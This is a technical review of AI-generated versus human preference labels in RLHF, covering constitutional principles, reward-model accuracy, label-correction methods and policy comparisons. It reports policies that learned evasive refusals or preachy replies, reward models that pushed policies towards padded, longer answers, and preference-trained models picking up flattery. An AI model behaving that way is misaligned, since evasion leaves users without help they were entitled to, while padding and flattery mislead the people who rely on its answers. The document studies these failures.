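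Even highly capable models sometimes disagree about a rule. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the cases on which the frontier models still differed under the full rulebook. In most of them, two provisions applied and each model cited a different one. The choice between the provisions depended on how suspicious to be of the user, which the rulebook did not settle.

### Predicting people's choices from written principles

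A labeler can follow a principle perfectly and still predict people badly if the principle isn't one that people use. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) therefore derived principles from human labels in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They showed a language model pairs of responses with the human choice marked and asked it for principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar principles, kept one from each group, and had the model apply each of these to the labeled pairs. The principles that reproduced the most labels became the constitution. A labeler then read the whole constitution, not one principle drawn at random, and predicted people's choices on new pairs.

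The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people each labeled. GPT-4o matched the human labels about as well with the extracted constitution as with a prompt that asked it only to pick the best response. The principles made the basis for its choices readable but did not improve its predictions of human choices. The model had probably already learned similar preferences in training.

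Reversing every human label gave a stricter test. The extracted principles then described the opposite of what people liked, so a labeler could score well only by following them over its default preferences. In the larger of two runs, with 324 pairs for extracting principles and 324 for testing, GPT-4o without a constitution matched 34% of the reversed labels, equivalent to 66% of the originals. With a constitution, it matched 61% of the reversed labels, within five points of its ordinary performance. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given constitutions that GPT-4o had written, did no better than chance. Constitutions had little effect on either model's agreement with the original labels, so only the reversed labels showed the difference in their ability to follow written principles.

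Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same team, applied the method with six models to AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a large collection of user votes, in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Labelers given 30 extracted principles matched 64.5% of new human labels on average. The researchers then rewrote weak principles using examples on which those principles had failed, but this raised the average only to 65.5%.

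A constitution that predicts people's labels well may not contain the principles they used. On PRISM, a constitution written by DeepSeek V3.1 matched 65.7% of new labels and one written by GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%, but the two had little in common. Many of DeepSeek's principles concerned relationships and understanding the user's feelings, while many of GPT-4o-mini's concerned practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Some principles also fitted only the pairs they were extracted from. Those that DeepSeek extracted from AlpacaEval were right an average of 88% of the time on the training pairs they applied to, but 59% of the time on new ones.

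Clifford and colleagues also had different models apply the same principle to the same pair. When both models judged the principle relevant, they picked the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the rewritten ones. A model that judged the same pairs twice picked the same response 80.5% of the time. Rerunning a model therefore changes its choice nearly 20% of the time, and switching to another model adds about eight percentage points of disagreement.

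Much of that addition comes from the weakest model. With the rewritten principles, GPT-5.4 Nano agreed with each of the other five models on only 65% to 67% of pairs, while those five agreed with one another on an average of 76.5%. DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another about 80% of the time, roughly as often as a model agrees with itself. Each of these pairwise figures is uncertain by around ten points, but they suggest, as the Cisco results do, that more capable models apply the same rule more similarly.

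### Combining principles that conflict

When some principles favor one response and some favor the other, the list alone does not determine a choice. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of settling such conflicts. In one, a model read the whole list and chose. In the other, each principle that applied had one vote and the majority won. With the original principles, the two methods gave the same answer on only 73.4% of pairs, and the model matched people 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the vote. Part of the list's apparent success therefore came from how the model itself weighed the considerations. With the rewritten principles, the vote reached 64.6%, close to the model's 65.5%.

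Constitutional AI handles conflicts between principles by picking one at random, which gives every principle the same weight even where it barely applies. In the experiments with extracted principles, the labeler could answer that a principle was not relevant, and often did. The average principle applied to between 7% and 26% of the training pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Anthropic's principles are much broader, but its prompt offered only the two responses as answers, so a labeler given an irrelevant principle still has to choose one and may fall back on its general preferences.

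People also give different reasons for liking the same response. To build their training data, Wang, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to extract about 1.2 million principles from written feedback, with up to three annotators commenting on each response. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had mentioned something very similar, which left about 100,000. The filter was deliberately strict and discarded many sound principles, so the share they kept understates how much people's reasons overlap. Still, the small share makes it less surprising that no short list of principles recovers much more than two-thirds of human choices.

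Criteria written for a single prompt avoid some of these conflicts, but judgments based on them can still differ from preference labels. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) had a large model write criteria from the user's instruction alone, then score each response separately. On 41,388 pairs from existing preference datasets, the scores agreed with the label 73.2% of the time and reversed its ranking about 20% of the time. The researchers trained smaller models only on the pairs where the scores and label agreed. When they then rewarded the criteria-writing model for reproducing preference labels, it predicted preferences better, but its criteria became less like those written by experts.

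Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked experts to judge both the criteria and the results. A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. A second model graded plans by the share of requirements they satisfied, and the researchers trained a policy on those grades. Machine learning experts approved 84% of the requirements and preferred the trained policy's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals. The 70% doesn't measure how often the experts agreed with the grader, because the trained policy's plan may not have earned the higher grade every time. In early experiments, though, training on the grades made plans much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy each requirement, and the researchers had to limit plan length. A grader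 can therefore apply each requirement correctly and still push the policy towards longer plans that nobody asked for.

### Evasive refusals in Anthropic's human labels

Principles and human labels are known to conflict over evasive answers, which crowdworkers rewarded in Anthropic's earlier work. A reply such as "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so raters usually prefer it when they compare responses only on harm. Bai and colleagues suspected that asking crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, rather than the more harmless one, had also contributed to this preference.

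In one of their examples, an assistant trained on the earlier labels declined to respond when asked how to get rid of homeless people. The assistant trained with Constitutional AI objected to the way the question described homeless people and discussed affordable housing, mental health care and addiction treatment. An annotator looking for harm could object to something in the longer answer but not in the refusal. If the labeler draws the principle of choosing the most helpful, honest and harmless response, it should pick the longer answer, and its label would then differ from the human one.

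The other principles differ in how strongly they discourage evasion, and none of the 16 mentions it. The three that warn against preachy, overreactive, accusatory or condescending responses could even favor a curt refusal. The three that mention helpfulness, one of which also includes such a warning, discourage evasion more directly. Most of the rest require only the less harmful or more ethical response, which leaves the labeler in much the same position as the earlier crowdworkers.

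Bai and colleagues found that their finished assistant was almost never evasive, but this doesn't show that the labels penalized evasion. Both responses in each pair came from a model they had already fine-tuned on revised answers, which were rarely evasive, so the labeler may seldom have had an evasive response to reject.

Anthropic later told the crowdworkers who compared its finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which also affects the Elo ratings in the paper. Changing the instruction can alter agreement a great deal even if the labeler stays the same. Suppose that 20% of pairs contain an evasive response and an equally harmless, engaged one. The labeler picks the engaged response in 90% of these pairs and agrees with people on 80% of all other pairs. If people favor the evasive response 80% of the time, and their choices within these pairs are independent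 of the labeler's, overall agreement is 69%. If people given the new instruction favor the engaged response 80% of the time, overall agreement is 79%.

If the labels on the Anthropic dialogues that Lee and colleagues used also favor evasive responses, their best agreement of about 72% on harmlessness may understate how well the labeler would match people told to value engagement. Nobody has analyzed the evasive pairs separately to measure the difference.

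### What a disagreement means

Whether a mismatch is the fault of the AI labeler or the human data depends on what the human labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that developers often mix them without noticing.

Under extension, annotators apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the developer has no reason to keep a label it considers wrong. Anthropic wanted an assistant that engages with difficult questions. On this view, the labels that favored evasion are errors, and a labeler that contradicts them does the annotators' job better than they did. The developer should therefore compare the labeler's choices with its own rather than with the crowdworkers', as Bai and colleagues did with the 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had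 ranked.

Annotators can also provide evidence about something the developer does not know. An annotator's label on whether advice for treating a burn is safe is only as reliable as the annotator's medical knowledge. If the labeler disagrees, that is a reason to consult someone qualified, since the labeler could easily be the one that is wrong. But when the developer wants to know whether most people would find a joke offensive, ordinary people's reactions are the evidence needed, and a labeler that predicts them badly is wrong, however carefully it applied its principle. Coyne adds that on such questions the developer should record what share of people object, since a majority vote would hide a divided public.

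Annotators have authority when they are entitled to decide how the system should behave. If a labeler follows the principle faithfully and disagrees with such annotators, the principle is at fault and the developer should rewrite it. Coyne argues that a lone annotator lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably also a developer that has agreed to be bound by the result. The crowdworkers Anthropic found through the online marketplaces Upwork and MTurk for its early data do not obviously meet either condition, so it is hard to defend the evasive labels as a decision the principles should have respected.

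Developers sometimes write a rule because people's immediate preferences conflict with it. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners to write a code for conversational AI. Among other things, it prohibits unsolicited flattery, claims to have emotions, and tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted. Huang and colleagues note that flattery and claims of unique understanding reliably get positive feedback from users, which is how models trained on preferences learn them. A labeler that applies this code well should disagree with users who enjoyed the flattery, and rising agreement with those users would suggest that it was applying the code less well. However, the code's rules are defaults that an adult can override by knowingly asking for role-play, so a labeler that penalizes every affectionate reply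 would be misapplying the code.

Developers could distinguish these cases by having people label the same pairs twice, once by overall preference and once under the principle that the labeler saw. Comparing the labeler with the overall-preference labels alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose the labeler matches the labels given under the principle on 90% of pairs, but those labels match the overall-preference labels on only 70%. Most of the disagreement then comes from the principle, and a larger labeler would not remove it. If the two figures were swapped, most of the disagreement would come from the labeler. With 200 pairs, the standard errors would be about 2 and 3 points, small enough to tell which source is larger.

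## Reward models trained on AI labels and on human labels

A reward model may average out a labeler's mistakes or learn them, depending on how many there are and, even more, on whether some feature of the responses predicts them.

### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Take a pair on which a share p of careful judges would prefer response A. Suppose a labeler starts from such a judgment but flips it with a fixed probability e, whatever the responses contain. The share of labels that favor A is then

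p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

If e is below one half, p′ is above 50% exactly when p is, so the better response still gets most of the labels. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, A gets 68% of them, and its lead in Bradley-Terry score shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Reward models rarely get several labels for one pair, but they can average over many similar pairs in much the same way.

Random flips still shrink the margin over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, so detecting the preference on close pairs takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. Flips also shrink score differences, which gives the divergence penalty more weight in policy training unless the developer adjusts it.

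Mistakes that follow a pattern have different effects from random ones. For example, two labelers could each be right on 80% of pairs, but one might err at random and the other by favoring longer responses.

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Random flips: labels right | Favors length: labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 2/3 | 80% | 100% |
| Better response is shorter | 1/3 | 80% | 40% |
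| All pairs | 1 | 80% | 80% |

With unlimited data from the first labeler, a reward model that learns the majority choice for each kind of pair is right on every pair. With the second labeler, it learns to always prefer the longer response and is right on only 67% of pairs. Adding more of the second labeler's labels would only reinforce the wrong rule. So a reward model can be more or less accurate than its labels, and the agreement rate isn't enough to predict which.

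Policy training can then make the reward model's errors worse. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a reward model can be accurate on average over the recorded comparisons and still fail, because the policy moves towards responses that were rare in that data. If padded answers decide only 2% of the pairs, misjudging all of them lowers accuracy by two percentage points, but a policy trained on that reward model can learn to pad every answer.

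### Accuracy on held-out human labels

For each task, Lee and colleagues tested reward models trained on human labels and on AI labels. They measured how often each model gave the higher score to the response people preferred in held-out pairs. All six reward models were versions of PaLM 2 XS. The AI labels came from PaLM 2 L, prompted with one fixed instruction per task. The last column repeats how often PaLM 2 L's own labels matched human preferences, measured on different pairs.

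| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels | Labeler's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The human-trained model is ahead on every task, by 5.1, 8.2 and 2.4 points. On summaries, the two models also started from different checkpoints, each from the one that worked better for it. The human-trained model still leads by 6.3 points when both start from the pretrained model and by 4.5 when both start from the SFT baseline, so the starting point doesn't change the result much.

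The test favors the human-trained model, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because its training labels and the test labels come from the same source. The raters' habits, such as a taste for longer summaries, appear in both sets, so a model that has learned them scores higher. Suppose such habits decide 10% of the pairs, and the human-trained model matches the raters on 70% of these while the AI-trained model matches them on 30%. That alone would produce a gap of four percentage points, even if the two models judge quality equally well. A fairer test would use labels from people who did not label the training data, preferably several per pair.

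The reward model trained on human labels of summaries also appears to average out much of the raters' scattered error. It matched held-out labels 79.3% of the time, while people judging these summaries agree with one another only 73–77% of the time. If the held-out pairs include close calls, as the human figures do, then under the ceiling model a single rater is right on about 84% to 87% of pairs and the reward model on 90% to 93%. Some of that advantage may come from habits the raters share rather than from greater accuracy.

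The models trained on AI labels did slightly worse than the model that labeled their training data. Lee and colleagues describe this training as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here a very small model imitated a large one, so it could lose some of the labeler's skill, and nothing in its training would correct the labeler's consistent errors.

### When the reward model beats its labeler

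The weakest labeler, PaLM 2 XS, was the exception. Its labels matched human judgments on 62.7% of summary pairs, but the reward model trained on them scored 66.4%.

Those figures come from two different test sets. The labeler's agreement covers only pairs on which the human was confident. Lee and colleagues describe no such filter for the reward models' held-out pairs, so those probably include more close calls, which should lower the reward models' scores. This could explain the drop from 78.0% to 74.2% for PaLM 2 L. A harder test would also mean that the rise from 62.7% to 66.4% for XS understates the improvement, so training probably did average out some of the noise in XS's labels.

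Position bias may explain this result. XS chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, and averaging the two orders can leave many of those labels near 50–50. Such labels lower the agreement rate but give the reward model almost no information about which response is better, so it would have learned mainly from the other 44%, where XS agreed with people an estimated 66% to 79% of the time.

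Averaging didn't help much, though. The ceiling model implies that XS's labels were right on about 66% of confident pairs. If its mistakes were random, each label would carry roughly a fifth as much information as a human one. A fifth of the dataset's 92,000 or so comparisons is still a lot of data, yet the reward model trained on XS's labels finished 13 points behind the one trained on human labels. Much of XS's error was therefore probably systematic, which a reward model learns rather than averages out.

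The same pattern appeared when PaLM 2 L labeled summaries using the plainest prompt, which had no written criterion. Its labels agreed with human judgments 76.1% of the time, and the reward model trained on them scored 77.9%. The reward model trained on labels from the detailed prompt with chain of thought scored lower, at 74.2%, although the policies trained on the two sets of labels ranked in the opposite order. One possible reason for the lower score is that written reasoning pushes the labeler's probabilities towards 0% or 100%, so its mistakes get nearly full weight in training. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

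### What a label costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one summary pair cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with people. They calculated the AI figure from GPT-4's price at the time for an 830-token prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning, then doubled it because the labeler sees each pair in both orders. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, for a post and two summaries averaging 304 words in total, and left out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts.

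A human label previously cost about 11 times as much as an AI label. At the 2026 prices in Lambert's textbook, it costs more than 100 times as much. Labeling all 92,000 summary pairs at those prices would cost at least $92,000 with people and less than $920 with AI.

It makes sense to spend part of the budget on human labels because collecting more AI labels doesn't remove the mistakes they all share. If mistakes were random, AI labels would be the better buy even from a poor labeler. Five labels that are each right 66% of the time carry about as much information as one that is right 85% of the time, and five AI labels cost less than five cents in total, compared with a dollar for one human label.

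### Sending some pairs to people

Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Another approach is to choose a human or AI labeler for each pair, depending on which is likely to do better. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels, then used the predictions to decide which pairs people should label.

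An invented example shows how sending hard pairs to people can improve accuracy. A fifth of the pairs are hard. The AI labeler is right on 90% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones, while people are right on 85% and 75%. Overall, AI labels alone are right 84% of the time and human labels alone 83%. Sending only the hard pairs to people raises accuracy to 87%, while sending a random fifth of all pairs leaves it at 84%.

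The right pairs for people to label are hard to find in advance. Liu and colleagues describe methods that pick the comparisons expected to be most informative for training the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison's information is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the predicted chance that the first response wins. This factor is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but only 0.09 when q is 0.9, so if the responses differ equally in other respects, the rule selects the pairs whose outcomes the reward model predicts least confidently. A reward model that has learned to favor length predicts confidently that long responses will win, so the rule may never select the pairs that would expose the problem. A random sample of pairs for human labeling would include some of them.

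### Human labels as a guide for AI labelers

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a pipeline to look for such errors directly. They started with 40 million public preference pairs. In the first stage, people carefully labeled a small set, and a reward model trained on AI-checked labels then predicted those human labels. For each pair in the human set, the pipeline retrieved similar unlabeled pairs. It retrieved eight if the prediction was wrong, and fewer if it was correct, with the number falling as the reward model's confidence rose. A group of large language models labeled the retrieved pairs, using prompts that included similar pairs with their human labels. The pipeline combined several answers from each model, then combined the results across models. The language models also used criteria written for each pair, rather than a principle from a constitution. After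 eight rounds, this stage had covered about a million pairs.

The second stage needed no further human work. The pipeline kept a pair if the reward model's preference matched the existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, served as another check. About 26 million pairs remained.

The team trained reward models of several sizes on these pairs. The table shows how often the models matched human judgments on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences.

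| Base model | Parameters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 77.3% |

GPT-4o, as a prompted judge, scored 67.7%, and the best earlier open reward models, with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.2%. Good data therefore compensated for a large difference in size. Within each family, agreement rose with the size of the reward model, but the labeler stayed the same, so these results don't show how labeler size affects agreement. The base model matters too. The two 8-billion-parameter models learned from the same pairs but scored 6.7 points apart, more than the gain from Qwen3's smallest version to its largest.

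Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 77.3% to 79.8%. Reversing labels makes them more accurate only if more than half were wrong, so the pipeline had apparently isolated pairs with an error rate above the one-half limit.

Tests on a single round of the first stage help separate the human and AI contributions. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Adding human-labeled examples to the prompt raised the score another 0.9 points, while human filtering raised it 2.3 points above the starting model's. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model.

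The advantage of human filtering came mostly from the notes and tools the annotators were given. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, hardly more than the language models did. With AI-written notes on what the user probably wanted and how to judge the pair, they reached 72.1. With search engines, code checks and AI assistants as well, they reached 74.2, so the "human" labels that helped most were made by people and AI together. Several of the benchmarks test correctness, which these tools help annotators check, so the gain might be smaller on matters of taste.

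### Correcting AI labels with a small human set

A developer can also keep all the AI labels and use a few human ones to estimate how they mislead. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same kind of pairwise loss, with a score computed from the policy's own probabilities. The correction needs some pairs that have both kinds of label:

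corrected loss = loss on all AI-labeled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the human-labeled pairs)

Suppose a policy that tends to give padded answers has a loss of 0.50 on the AI labels, and a plainer policy has a loss of 0.55. On the human-labeled pairs, the padded policy's loss is 0.12 lower with AI labels than with human labels, and the plainer policy's is 0.02 lower. Adding these gaps to the original losses gives corrected losses of 0.62 and 0.57, so training now favors the plainer policy. If the human-labeled responses came from a different model than the AI-labeled ones, the method also reweights the human-labeled pairs to resemble the AI-labeled pairs.

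According to the theory, good AI labels and human labels complement each other. The part of the error bound that comes from the human set scales with √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. At 20% disagreement, each human label counts as about five in this part of the bound.

In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the correct labels, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. Another test used no constitution. Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels, and the larger Qwen3-30B supplied labels in place of human ones. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, close to PaLM 2 XS's rate of agreement with people. The table shows win rates against reference responses, as judged by language models.

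| Test | Labels simply pooled | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between pooled and fully correct labels when the mistakes were random, but only 60% when they came from a real model. This suggests that random mistakes are easier to correct than AI bias, though the tests also differed in other ways, including the judge. No policy was trained on the human labels alone, so it is unclear how much the AI labels added. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and matches or exceeds the results of training on entirely human-labeled data.

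In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included the missing baseline and tested reward models directly. They kept the original labels, which they treat as human, on 5% of a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Small reward models labeled the rest without a written criterion, and their mistakes were concentrated on style, such as length and formatting. The table shows the final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs.

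| Labeler's agreement | Human labels only | Pooled | Standard correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

When AI labels agreed with human labels 66% of the time, adding about 74,000 of them to about 3,900 human labels made the reward model worse. If the mistakes had been random at that rate, the AI labels should have been more useful than the human set, so the harm probably came from a pattern in the mistakes. In a separate test with 20% random label flips and only 1% human labels, the reward model scored about 70% when trained on the pooled labels, compared with 64% when trained on the human labels alone.

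The standard correction removes the labeler's bias on average, but its estimate of that bias is noisy when there are few human labels, however many AI labels there are. ABC-Align accepts some bias to reduce this noise. It gives the human correction a weight of roughly B²/(B² + S/n), where B is the labeler's bias, S is the noise from each human label, and n is the number of human labels. With B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the weight is 0.5 for 100 human labels and 0.99 for 10,000. The method estimates this weight during training.

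With an AI labeler at 50% agreement, ABC-Align scored five points higher than training on the human labels alone, which is hard to explain. Such a labeler should add no useful information, so in theory the two scores should be roughly equal. Either the method helps for some reason unrelated to the AI labels, or results vary by several points between training runs, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

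All of these corrections also assume the human labels are correct. If a few thousand crowdworker labels favor evasive refusals, the correction will shift the AI labels towards evasion, even where the AI labeler followed its principle correctly.

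## Policies trained on AI labels and on human labels

The most direct way to compare two sets of labels is to train a policy on each and ask people which policy writes better responses. But training involves many other decisions, and in most published comparisons something besides the labels differed.

### Elo scores in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues rated their policies with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters. It gives the probability that judges prefer the first policy's response:

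probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

Anthropic collected the preferences by having crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations. At each turn, two different models each wrote a response and the worker picked one. This produced 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots, or saved copies, of the models. The snapshots form 276 possible pairs, so each pair averaged only about 29 harmlessness comparisons. Elo scores make up for the small number per pair by combining all the comparisons. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A scores higher than C even if nobody compared them. Each snapshot took part in an average of 678 harmlessness comparisons, enough to give its score a standard error of roughly 13 points if its opponents' scores were known exactly.

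One group of policies learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional policies learned from human helpfulness labels and from AI harmlessness labels based on randomly drawn principles. Crowdworkers judged the constitutional policies more harmless than the first group at the same level of helpfulness. The constitutional version whose labeler wrote out a chain of thought was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version whose labeler did not.

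The judges' instructions favored the constitutional policies. Anthropic told the judges to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the policy trained on human labels had learned from older ones that probably rewarded evasion.

An invented example shows how much judges' views on evasiveness could affect the comparison. Suppose that on 40% of harmful prompts the human-trained policy evades the question and the constitutional policy engages with it, and both responses are harmless. On the other prompts, judges split evenly. If judges pick the engaged response 80% of the time, the constitutional policy wins 62% of all comparisons and leads by 85 Elo points. If they pick the evasive response 80% of the time, the constitutional policy trails by 85 points.

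The human-trained policy's harmlessness Elo score fell in the later stages of training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that growing evasiveness was the cause. They also trained a model on human ratings to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, and by that measure the human-trained policy kept getting less harmful. The fall in its Elo score therefore probably reflects the judges' dislike of evasion.

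The policies also started from different models. The human-trained policies began as a pretrained language model, while the constitutional ones began as a model fine-tuned on answers revised to be more harmless. Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model was already more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained one. Bai and colleagues trained only two of the four possible combinations of starting model and harmlessness label, so the Elo gap could come from the labels, the fine-tuning or both.

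Comparing the constitutional policy with its own starting point avoids both problems. Reinforcement learning made the policy significantly more harmless, so it did learn something from the AI labels. Too much training made it harsh towards users, or led it to tell nearly everyone who wrote a harmful prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The Elo results show that a policy can do well without human harmlessness labels, but they don't show whether human labels collected under the new instruction would have worked as well or better.

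### General and specific principles

In a later Anthropic study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) removed one of these confounds. They trained three 175-billion-parameter policies from the same partly trained helpful model, using the same prompts and the same number of training steps but different reward models.

| Policy | AI labels | Human labels |
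|---|---|---|
| General principles only | 97,706, under nine general principles | none |
| General principles and helpfulness | the same 97,706 | 97,706 for helpfulness |
| Original constitution | 97,706, under the 16 earlier principles | 97,706 for helpfulness |

The labeler again saw one randomly drawn principle per comparison. The nine general principles are all versions of "do what's best for humanity". Under one of them, for example, the labeler judges which response is less of a threat to humanity.

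Crowdworkers found the second policy as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless. The first policy matched the third on harmlessness after 250 steps, but then became evasive and kept getting less helpful. Its harmlessness score also dropped, because Anthropic had again told the judges to penalize evasion. The first policy scored as the most harmless of the three on the 0-to-4 harmfulness scale, which does not penalize evasion.

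The near-tie between the second and third policies suggests that the exact principles matter less than one might expect, but the policies' labels also differed in other ways. The general labels covered questions about traits such as a desire for power, and a 6.4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. The labels under the original constitution covered requests for harmful content, a 175-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and the labeler reasoned before choosing. No policy used human harmlessness labels, so the study can't show how AI labels compare with human ones.

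The researchers also varied the size of the reward model while keeping the labeler the same. Reward models trained on the general principles recognized the problematic traits well only at 175 billion parameters, and did much worse at 52 billion. A capable labeler may therefore not be enough if the reward model is too small to learn what the labels have in common.

### A controlled comparison

Lee and colleagues kept far more constant between the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels. For each task, both policies started from the same SFT baseline and were trained with the same reinforcement learning method, and their reward models learned from the same response pairs. PaLM 2 L produced the AI labels from one fixed instruction per task, and the policies were versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

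Raters saw several policies' responses to the same prompt and ranked them without ties. Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 of these sets of responses across all their experiments, and three people ranked each set. Their rankings were reasonably consistent, with a Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 means identical rankings).

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, length-corrected |
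|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trained against SFT baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-trained against SFT baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-trained against human-trained | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters for the AI-trained policy, 161 for the human-trained one and 132 for the baseline. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. On summaries, the correction removes more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline. It may remove too much, because covering more of the post can make a longer summary better.

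Correcting for length also moves the head-to-head result on summaries from an even split to 53–47 in favor of the human-trained policy. The two policies' average lengths differ by only three characters, which should shift the result by about one point, judging by the corrections against the baseline. The remaining two points may come from variation in length between individual summaries or from error in the regression.

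On harmlessness, raters marked each response separately as harmful or harmless. The baseline gave harmless responses 64% of the time, the human-trained policy 76% and the AI-trained policy 88%. After length correction, the figures are 64%, 78% and 91%. The AI-trained policy gave about half as many harmful responses as the human-trained one, a statistically significant difference.

Lee and colleagues don't explain this gap. The human labels may have been noisy, since people often see no difference in harmlessness between two responses. The policy trained on AI labels may also have refused more often. A curt refusal counts as harmless, and the study has no helpfulness ratings for these policies. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, judges penalized evasion. Policies trained on AI labels did better under both standards, so evasiveness alone is less likely to explain either result.

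The reward models for summaries started from different checkpoints, and the way Lee and colleagues picked the final version of each policy could also have favored one side. They took four high-scoring candidates, had a language model compare their responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. The language model might have favored versions whose responses an AI labeler would also rate highly. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after they corrected for length, neither kind of label led to a meaningful improvement over the baseline.

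The researchers noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details in its summaries, such as an age for the author that the post never mentioned. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When people blindly ranked 70 examples on accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two policies did not differ significantly.

### What an even split can show

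A result that isn't significantly different from 50% doesn't show that the two policies are equally good. How unequal they could be depends on the number of ratings in each comparison, and Lee and colleagues report only the total. If a comparison used 500 sets of responses and we count each set once, an observed 50% has a 95% interval of about 46% to 54%. People could then prefer the policy trained on human labels 54% of the time, and the test would still often find no significant difference. Using three raters per set narrows the interval somewhat, but less than tripling the number of sets would, because all three raters judge the same responses.

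Showing that two policies are equally good requires a different test. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. With a margin of three percentage points either way, two truly equal policies would need about 2,400 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing, which is more than Lee and colleagues collected across all their experiments.

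The results rule out a large advantage for human labels on these two tasks, but not a small one. On summaries, the policy trained on human labels leads by two points in win rate against the baseline and by six points head to head after length correction, though neither lead is strong evidence of an advantage. A difference that small may not be worth the cost to a developer who pays a hundred times more for a human label than for an AI label.

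### Combining AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. After correcting for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the combined one 48% of the time, or 46% after correction. The uncorrected differences are not significant, so adding AI labels may have done no harm, but it brought no visible benefit. The researchers suggest using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses.

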